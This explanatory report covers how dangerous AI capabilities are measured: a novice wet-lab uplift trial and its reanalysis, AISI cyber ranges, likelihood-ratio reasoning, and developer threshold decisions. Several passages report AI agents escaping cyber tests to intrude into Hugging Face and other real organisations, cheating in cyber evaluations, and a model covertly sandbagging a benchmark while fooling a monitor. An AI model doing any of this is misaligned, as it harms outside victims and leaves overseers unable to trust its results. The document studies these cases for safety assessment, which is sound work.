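Some critics of these trials object that novices are the wrong people to test because specialists can get more out of a model. Hong and colleagues accept much of this objection. They suggest that the difference in expertise may explain why AI systems have helped trained researchers in other studies while novices in their trial gained so little, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

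It still makes sense to test novices, because they far outnumber experts and one of the main fears about language models is that they will give dangerous skills to people who lack them. An expert who can complete a task without help has little room to improve their success rate, although a model might still save them time or help with something new.

In the Active Site data, previous biology experience did not clearly change how much people benefited from the models in the cell task (*P* = 0.27). But the participants all had very little experience, and the comparison covers only one task, so it shows almost nothing about how much a trained virologist would benefit.

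Trials with experts would be harder to run. METR's post calls for pilot studies to begin now, but notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success in original research is harder to define than success in a standard procedure. Work closer to real weapons would also need more careful oversight. The novice trial alone cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running.

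Novices in a trial may also differ from novices with harmful aims. The participants at Active Site worked for at most 156 hours, whereas a determined person could keep trying for years. They could not ask other people for help, and they may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a novice with harmful aims would first have to obtain. The trial could therefore underestimate or overestimate both the chance that a real attempt succeeds and how much a model would help.

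## Finding where assistance failed in the 2025 laboratory trial

The Active Site trial found that language models did not help novices complete the core laboratory tasks, but the success rate doesn't show why. The models may have given good advice that the novices lacked the skill to carry out, or bad advice that would have failed even for an expert. The difference matters for Model M, which is newer than the models in the trial. A better model could help a lot if bad advice was the problem, but might help very little if the novices lacked practical skill.

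On 6 November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the trial's records that tries to separate these explanations. They looked closely at the DNA assembly task, also called cloning. According to Hong and colleagues, the model group led on all of the trial's 22 smaller steps except the final step of this task.

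### Matching conversations with notebooks

Participants in the cloning task first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a library of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this at a computer and needed manual skill only afterwards. Rodriguez and colleagues studied the choice of pieces because later success depended on it and it was easy to check. They also expected models to get the choice right when users supplied enough context.

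Active Site had kept the participants' conversations with the models, requests for materials and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues used these records and timing data to reconstruct what each participant did.

No single record would have been enough to show where assistance failed. Suppose a baker asks a model which flour to use, and her loaf fails to rise. Her conversation with the model shows which flour it recommended, her shopping list shows which flours she bought, and her notes show which one she used. If she bought three kinds, the shopping list can't show whether she used the right one, so her notes are needed. If she used the wrong one, only the conversation shows whether the model recommended it.

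| Model's advice | What the participant did | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Followed it | The model's mistake |
| Right | Did something else | The participant misunderstood or distrusted the advice |
| None, because nobody asked | Chose wrongly | The participant did not know what to ask |
| Right | Followed it | Poor technique, bad luck or a mistake at another step |

### From 77 people to 12

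Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 requested materials for the cloning task. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 people made the correct DNA, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including some wrong ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which pieces each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

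| Stage of the cloning task | People remaining | People lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 17 |

In the new count, 17 people failed at the hands-on stage, down from 44. Another 31 based their last attempt on a plan that could not have worked. The remaining 17 never requested materials. Some of them may have left the trial early, since 13 people in the model group attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions.

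In their paper on the trial, Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, a co-author, told Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many people had a faulty plan.

That number may include participants who ignored correct advice or picked the pieces without asking a model, so it doesn't show how many people the models misled. The counts also cover only the model group. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task, so at least that many found a workable plan without a model. Hong and colleagues found that the model group requested materials sooner but both groups requested the right ones at similar rates. That comparison used the same generous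 definition of a correct request, so it may hide a difference in what the two groups used.

### Two estimates of hands-on success

The original count implies that people who had the right materials succeeded at the hands-on work

12/56 ≈ 21%

of the time. Counting only those whose last attempt used the right pieces and the right method gives

12/29 ≈ 41%

The first figure understates practical skill because its denominator includes people whose plans would have failed however well they carried them out.

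The 41% success rate among the 29 people who got the plan right is probably too high an estimate for the 31 who got it wrong. Those 29 may also have been more careful or more able, and therefore better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan. If the other 31 had done just as well with one, about 13 of them would have succeeded, for a total of 25. If none of them could have done the hands-on work, the total would have stayed at 12.

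Using each person's last attempt may also inflate the hands-on success rate. A beginner might choose the right pieces, make a mistake at the bench, conclude that the pieces were wrong and switch to others. The new count would include this as a planning failure, although the person first failed at the bench. If ten of the 27 people with the wrong pieces had done this, the rate would be 12 out of 39, or 31%.

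The error could also go in the other direction. Some of the 17 people who failed with the right plan may have had good technique but followed bad advice about a later step, such as how long to wait or how much of something to add. With only 29 people, the 41% has a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 59% from chance alone.

Better advice on the cloning plan would probably not have changed the trial's main result. The primary outcome also required producing a harmless virus, which only 14 people in the model group managed. Four of those 14 completed all three core tasks, so a correct cloning plan could have added at most ten more. If all ten had lacked only that plan and 41% had succeeded with it, the total would have been about eight, short of the 13 needed for a statistically significant benefit. Bad advice may also have held people back in the virus task, but the cloning counts can't show that.

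### Newer models and poor prompts

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared models from mid-2025 with models from 2026. They report that the older models made several consequential mistakes that the newer ones do not make. In their example, an older model recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right.

The older models also performed much worse with poor prompts. A beginner may ask which pieces to use without giving the model their sequences or explaining the goal. An expert would know to include this information, and a good model might ask for it.

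A model that handles poor prompts better than its predecessor can improve novices' results by much more than it improves benchmark scores. Suppose an old model gives correct advice 80% of the time with good prompts and 30% with poor ones, while a new model does so 95% and 85% of the time. On a benchmark with carefully written questions, the new model would score 15 points higher. If four in five of a novice's prompts were poor, the novice would get correct advice 40% of the time from the old model and 87% of the time from the new one, a gain of 47 points.

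Prompting may also help explain a difference between trials. In the computer-based study described earlier, novices with models from the same period averaged 77.8% on a coding task about DNA fragments. According to SecureBio, the fragments in that task must assemble into a target sequence and meet set size requirements. At Active Site, by contrast, participants received only a general goal and had to work out for themselves what to ask.

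Better prompts don't always help, though. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as agents that operated specialised biology software. They wrote prompts with increasing amounts of biological detail to imitate increasingly knowledgeable users. More detail generally improved results when the agents redesigned a green fluorescent protein, but many models seemed to do worse with more detail when working on a viral protein. Lee and colleagues think the extra biology didn't address the agents' problems, which often involved handling data and running the software.

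Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra one-sentence hints and found that newer models still depend on what the user asks. The 2026 models may no longer have the weaknesses that hurt novices in the cloning task, but they may still need expert guidance on other tasks.

### What replaying old questions can't show

Giving participants' old questions to a new model is much cheaper than repeating an eight-week trial. It can show that the new model answers them better, but not what the participants would have done next.

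Each answer in a conversation affects what the participant asks next. If an old model recommended the wrong piece of DNA, the participant's next ten questions might have been about why the experiment failed. If a new model had given the right answer at the start, the participant would have asked different questions, and there is no record of those. Even the right first answer might not have fully helped, because the participant could have misread it or trusted a video more.

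Better advice at one step can also expose problems at the next. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt and so tested their practical skill with one. If a new model had given everyone such a plan, 31 more people would have reached the bench with one, and some might have made mistakes that nobody has seen yet.

The choice of questions can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 60% of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If researchers replay only the questions the old model got wrong, its original answers will score 0% and the new model will score about 60%. A fair comparison needs questions the old model got right as well as those it got wrong, and fresh answers from both models. Researchers should also check whether the new model's training data included material from the trial, which Active Site described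 publicly in February 2026.

If Model M answered the old questions well, that would be a reason to expect more uplift than the 2025 trial found. Rodriguez and colleagues likewise say only that future studies with more advanced models "could find greater uplift". We can't estimate how much greater by replaying the questions, because a replay leaves out the participants and the laboratory.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

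Tacit knowledge can mean muscle memory, the ability to see when something has gone wrong, or small tricks that experienced people never write down. A model could explain some of the tricks, but the person would still have to practise.

Some writers think this kind of skill is the main barrier. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and that reading cannot replace it. In a later essay, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera adds that many difficult steps have to succeed in sequence, so help with a few of them would leave the overall chance of success very low. This is a good reason to doubt that a novice would succeed at the whole task, but a small improvement at every step would still multiply into a large relative gain.

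*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) takes a similar view of the Active Site trial. It contrasts the trial with the computer-based study and concludes that the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. It notes that both groups at Active Site rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that people learn manual techniques better by watching than by reading.

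Rodriguez and colleagues attribute more of the failure to the models. Their organisation, SecureBio, has taken a position in this dispute by publishing an essay whose title calls the tacit knowledge barrier a myth. Their own conclusion is more moderate: they accept that practical know-how matters a great deal in any biological protocol, but argue that model mistakes may explain part of the trial's low uplift.

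The counts support that conclusion for the cloning task. Olvera lists DNA assembly among the manual steps, but of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen the wrong pieces of DNA, a mistake they could have avoided at a computer. Treating the 12 successes among 56 people as a measure of manual skill therefore overestimates the physical barrier.

The cell task results also suggest that models can help with more than intellectual work. Growing cells takes careful technique, and it was the task with the strongest evidence that models helped. Hong and colleagues report that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for it, whereas cloning required sequence analysis, which the models often did badly. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site also sees signs that models helped modestly with tasks involving tacit knowledge. The internet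 group's success with cells suggests that novices can also learn at least some of this skill on their own.

The physical barrier remains. Of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan, 17 still failed, despite a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts during the trial. This result conflicts with the title 80,000 Hours gave one part of an interview with Richard Moulange, "The end of the 'tacit knowledge' barrier". Real weapons work would also include steps that the trial did not test.

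The two explanations also overlap. An experienced biologist might have noticed that a model had recommended the wrong piece of DNA, but a novice had little reason to doubt it. The novice's failure would then result from both the model's mistake and the lack of experience needed to catch it. A more accurate model would remove the first cause and make the second matter less, even if the novice learned nothing.

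A novice's physical skill would matter even less if someone else did the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls for tests in which a novice uses a model to design an experiment and trained staff or robots carry it out. In the cloning task, perfect execution of the participants' plans would have raised the number of successes from 12 to 29. The other 31 people who requested materials would still have failed unless the staff had corrected their plans.

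A future trial could measure the physical barrier directly by giving a third group of novices the correct plan at the start. Random assignment would make this group about as able as the others, so its success rate would not depend on which novices chose the right pieces. With 60 people in the group and a success rate near 41%, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points.

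## Testing a whole cyberattack in a simulated network

In the Active Site trial, novices carried out the models' advice by hand, which made it hard to tell the models' mistakes from the novices'. A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out all of it without a human user. Evaluators can simulate a company's network, let the agent attack it and record how far it gets, without endangering anyone. They can then reset the network and repeat the test.

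Attacking a simulated network is also closer to the real task than growing a harmless virus is to making a dangerous one. Commands that take over a simulated server would also take over a real server with the same software and weaknesses.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, decided early on to automate its cyber tests. It did so partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release, one of its researchers explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*.

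### Questions, exercises and networks

A question set tests a model's answers about computer security. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers, in which the model must move from one to the next until it reaches a goal such as control of the whole network.

| Test | What the model must do | Which of the five steps a good result supports |
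|---|---|---|
| Question set | Answer questions about security | The model can express the information |
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Break into one target | The output is correct for one part of an attack |
| Cyber range | Complete a long chain of steps | The output is correct and complete for an attack on that network |

A cyber range also tests part of the fifth step, whether the output helps an actor. Someone who couldn't attack the network alone gains a lot if they can tell an agent to do it. But the test has no comparison group, so it can't show how much a particular model adds to what that person could already do.

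Capture-the-flag exercises were once hard enough to separate the best models. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview had also solved the six longest exercises in another set on every attempt. AISI estimated that each of the six would take an expert more than eight hours. Because Mythos Preview solved them every time, those exercises could no longer show whether a later model was better.

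Success on separate exercises may also not predict success in a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, with older Claude models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 exercises, but in a simulated network, or cyber range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is three months older than Opus 4.6. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than exercises.

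### The 32-step network

One of AISI's ranges, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network with about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes the newer Mythos Preview as much stronger than the earlier one, so a result for "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous unless it specifies which version AISI tested.

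In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published further results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release its weights later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Four publicly released closed models had completed it by then, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

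Kimi K3 did much worse on a different kind of test, in which models had to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. A model can evidently complete The Last Ones without being able to do this harder work, so completing the range is poor evidence that a model could break into well-made software.

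The results also depend on how many tokens the evaluator lets a model use. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score. An attempt of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, which an attacker could easily afford.

### How reliable each step has to be

Suppose an agent has the same chance *p* of getting past each of the 32 steps, and its success at one step doesn't affect the next. It can retry a step after a mistake, so *p* is its chance of getting past the step eventually. Its chance of completing the range is *p*³², and the completion rates of the two versions of Mythos Preview would require

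*p* = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

*p* = 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984

The chance of getting stuck at each step would therefore have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%. That small change is enough to double the completion rate for a 32-step attack. For a 100-step attack, it would raise the completion rate about tenfold, from about 2% to 20%.

AISI's averages suggest that the steps are not equally hard. With *p* at 0.963, an agent that stopped at its first failure would complete

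*p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² ≈ 18

steps on average, but the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three full attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps each. The calculation predicts that failed attempts would end after about 12.

Opus 4.6 also fits the calculation poorly. An average of 16 steps would imply a reliability of about 95.3% per step and a completion rate of 22%, or about two completions in ten attempts, but it had none. Ten attempts are too few to rule out equally hard steps, since a model with a 22% completion rate would fail all ten about 9% of the time. But easy early steps followed by a few much harder ones would explain both results. In that case, a new model that could solve one of the hard steps might complete the range often, even though earlier models almost never did.

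AISI notes that an agent may stop at a particular step because it lacks the hacking skill for it or because it can't keep planning and working for so long, so the stopping point alone doesn't show the cause. The agent may also fail before it reaches the part that the evaluators most want to test. The early version of Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, which includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the failure provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

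### What ten attempts can show

A model that completes 3 of 10 attempts could have a true completion rate well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range when there are few attempts. If *r* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

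| Model | Attempts completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap considerably. If the versions were equally reliable and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time. The results from this range alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that the early one could not, which makes an improvement more likely.

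Small differences in results are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's first result for GPT-5.5 as 2 completions out of 10, and AISI's post in May gives 3 out of 10. One extra completion is too little evidence to conclude that the model had improved or had caught up with the early version of Mythos Preview.

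More attempts would narrow the interval around each model's completion rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had completed 30 and 60 of 100 attempts, their intervals would have been about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, which don't overlap. At $85 each, 100 attempts would cost $8,500, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site uplift trial. Newer models may cost more to run, but cost would rarely be a good reason to stop at ten attempts.

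However, all of these attempts would be on the same network, so the interval reflects chance variation between attempts but not differences between networks. A thousand attempts at The Last Ones would give a very precise completion rate for that network alone. An evaluator who wanted to know how the model would do on other networks would do better to build more of them.

### What the simulation lacks

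The Last Ones is easier to attack than a well-defended company network. Nobody is watching for intruders, there is no defensive software, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. Its builders also included a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. The agent starts inside the network, whereas a real attacker would first have to get in. AISI concludes that models that complete the range can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once they have access, but it can't say whether they could attack well-defended ones.

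Alarms alone could greatly reduce the completion rate. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps, it would avoid being stopped in only 0.95³², or about 19%, of attempts. A completion rate of 60% would then fall to about 12%. An agent that knew about the alarms might do better than this by acting more cautiously, but it might also take longer or give up a route it would have used in the simulation.

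Failed attempts also have worse consequences for an attacker outside a simulation. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. In the simulation, failed attempts only use computing time, but a real company that detected the first attempt might fix the weakness before the second.

An agent may also complete a test in a way the test's designers did not intend. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read the record of a successful attempt and check that the agent carried out the attack.

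AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. As of 26 October 2026, its blog listed no posts on the results of such a test. In July, it described using several models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its own defended research platform. AISI found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is evidence that models can help find weaknesses in a real system, but AISI's engineers and security staff worked with the models, so it doesn't show what an agent could have done alone.

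*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside test by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack any that were fully hardened. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in, but scored almost the same on avoiding detection (52% vs. 51%). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which places Astra at the company's Critical level for cyber risk, describes it as able to find new flaws in "many well-protected systems". Both accounts may be right, because a system can be well protected without being fully hardened.

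### Intrusions into real organisations

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's cyber tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published after six days of work at OpenAI, also describes a coordinated hack lasting several days. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three other organisations.

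These intrusions are strong evidence that some of the models' hacking ability works outside a simulation. The agents attacked systems that nobody had built for a test and whose owners had not agreed to let them in, so the ease of simulated networks can't explain the results. The evidence also doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of how dangerous a model's output looks.

One success shows that an attack was possible against one target under the conditions at the time, but not how often the same agents would succeed. An agent that can break into half of all companies and one that can break into 1 in 100 could both produce a single confirmed intrusion, depending on how many companies they tried.

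Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but this is not the models' success rate against real organisations, because the tests were not supposed to involve outside systems and most runs probably never included an attempt to enter one. Calculating a success rate would require a count of the organisations that the models tried and failed to enter.

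The victims may also have been easier targets than others. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face, by contrast, disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Success against these four organisations is a reason to worry about others with similar defences, but it does not show how the agents would do against a bank with a large security team.

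It's also unclear how much of this capability an ordinary user would have. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, running with reduced safeguards. The agents used a very large amount of computing and shared their discoveries, which OpenAI believes made them far more capable than any one alone. A customer running a single agent behind the public product's filters would have much less capability available. Someone who stole the model's weights could remove the filters, but would still have to pay for enough computing to run a large group of agents.

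## Combining the evidence into a decision

An official rarely has evidence as clear as an intrusion into a real company. For Model M, she might have a probe that detects hazardous biology, plans that passed an expert review, and a small trial that found no benefit to novices. She needs a way to decide how much each should change her mind.

### Weighing a result by its likelihood ratio

A result is good evidence that a model has usable harmful capability if models with that capability produce it much more often than models without it. The likelihood ratio measures this:

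likelihood ratio = P(result if usable) / P(result if not usable)

A ratio above 1 is evidence for the capability, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. To update her estimate, the official converts her probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), and multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose "usable" means that Model M would at least double a novice's chance of completing a suitable proxy task. The official starts with a 10% probability that M meets this definition, which is odds of 1 to 9. All the figures in this table are invented.

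| Result for Model M | Chance if usable | Chance if not usable | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe detects hazardous biology | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Written plans pass expert grading | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 48% |
| Trial finds no significant benefit | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 41% |

The probe result hardly changes her estimate because almost any model trained on internet text would produce it. The 0.95 in the table is the share of models with usable harmful capability in which researchers could fit a probe as accurate as Model M's. It is not the accuracy of Model M's probe, which also happens to be 95%.

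The expert grading changes her estimate a lot because few models without the capability would pass it. The trial changes it only a little, since it would miss a doubling 70% of the time. If the trial had found a significant benefit, the ratio would have been 0.30/0.05, or 6, and her estimate would have risen from 48% to 85%. A small trial can therefore raise her estimate much more than it can lower it. A trial with 95% power that found no significant benefit would have lowered it to about 5%.

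Together the three results multiply the odds by about 6.2. An official who started at 1% would end at 6%, and one who started at 50% would end at 86%, so two careful people could read the same evidence and still disagree. Results for similar earlier models are probably the best basis for a starting estimate.

Nobody has measured most of these probabilities for real tests, so an answer of "41%" would look far more precise than it is. The calculation is still useful because the official has to consider how often a model without the capability would produce the same result, a rate that safety reports seldom include.

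### Results that overlap

The official may multiply the ratios only if the results are independent once she knows whether the model is usable. Suppose a second panel of experts grades the same plans with the same rubric and passes them too. Multiplying by 8 again would raise 48% to 88%. But if the plans contain a mistake that only shows up in the laboratory, both panels will probably miss it. The right ratio for the second panel takes the first result into account:

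P(second pass if usable, given the first pass) / P(second pass if not usable, given the first pass)

If these probabilities were 0.95 and 0.80, the ratio would be 1.19 and her estimate would rise only to 53%.

Model M's 80% on the multiple-choice test is missing from the table for the same reason. A model that writes plans good enough to pass expert grading will almost always know the facts the test covers, so the score adds little to the grading. Tests can also share flaws, such as drawing questions from the same published papers or relying on the same automated judge. A trial that measures what people achieve shares few of these flaws with a written test, so it is more valuable as a second piece of evidence than another written test.

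### Showing that a capability exists and ruling it out

One confirmed success at a realistic task can show that a model has a capability, but ruling the capability out requires the model to fail a test that a capable model would almost always pass.

Easy tests are therefore best for ruling out usable harmful capability. Suppose 99% of models with the capability would pass an easy knowledge test, and so would 60% of those without it. If a model failed, the likelihood ratio would be 0.01/0.40, and a 10% estimate that it had the capability would fall to about 0.3%. If it passed, the estimate would rise only to about 15%. Passing a hard test would raise the estimate much more, while failing one would lower it only slightly.

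| Test | What it can show | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for a hazardous topic | Very little | Very little |
| Easy knowledge test | Little, since many harmless models pass | The capability, if a version that doesn't refuse fails with the tools users would have |
| Expert-graded plan | Probable capability | Little, unless the graders tried hard to get good work out of the model |
| Full task in a laboratory or simulated network | That the model can do that task | Little, since it might succeed at another attempt |
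| Large trial with people | That the model helps people like the participants | A benefit above a limit set in advance |

Today's leading models pass most of the easy tests, but few have taken the hard ones, so developers end many reports by saying they "cannot rule out" a capability. According to *Section 2*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to risk, has focused less since February 2026 on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

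A low score can rule out a capability only if the model tried to do well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI also told it to avoid detection and had another system read its written reasoning. That system caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

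OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would sandbag on its own initiative. But a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model can sandbag covertly.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High" in biology

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two levels for biology. A model reaches "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help.

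In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and operate software, as having High capability in biology. It did this as a precaution and acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI made the same decision about Astra. It ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge and based the threshold for each on experts' results.

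| Test in OpenAI's report on Astra | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passes. The test of tacit knowledge is a pass only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and the rest of its score came from about 16 refusals or partial answers. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on what the model knows, which makes sense for ruling a capability out. It is poor evidence that the capability exists, since a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in some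 scores to safety training.

The three passes also overlap, because all the tests measure written answers to laboratory problems. OpenAI believes two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and adds that trials in real laboratories could change its conclusion. "High" therefore means that OpenAI applies the safeguards for a model that could help novices, though it has not shown that Astra helps them.

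For the Critical level, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of biological experiments. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests, and OpenAI concluded that the model did not need Critical safeguards. Astra came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble, with a rank correlation of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls its thresholds preliminary.

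Whether these failures rule out Critical capability depends on how often a Critical model would fail such tests. Such a model might help an expert mainly by suggesting ideas and still be bad at predicting measurements. However, OpenAI ran several of the tests on a version that doesn't refuse, so refusals don't explain the low scores on those tests.

### Astra's "Critical" in cybersecurity

The evidence for Astra's cybersecurity designation is much more direct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places a model at the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

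OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level. By 1 September, the company had decided that Astra met it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

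OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and a hardened operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised the work for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. The experts then asked it to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

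These attacks show that Astra can compromise hardened software. OpenAI describes only two such targets, so whether Astra can do this in "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34) but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI's experts let Astra run up to 64 agents at once, and extra effort of that kind may explain part of the difference between their results and Irregular's. Outsiders can't check the browser result yet, because OpenAI is withholding the product's name while its maintainers fix the flaws.

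None of the evidence OpenAI gives for the designation comes from a probe of Astra's knowledge. In its biology tests, OpenAI uses what it calls probes to identify refusals, but it doesn't specify what kind of probes they are. It also added activation classifiers, which read a model's internal state, to GPT-5.6 to detect attempts at cyber abuse. Those classifiers are a safeguard and don't measure what the model can do.

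### Anthropic's thresholds for known and new weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, while CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

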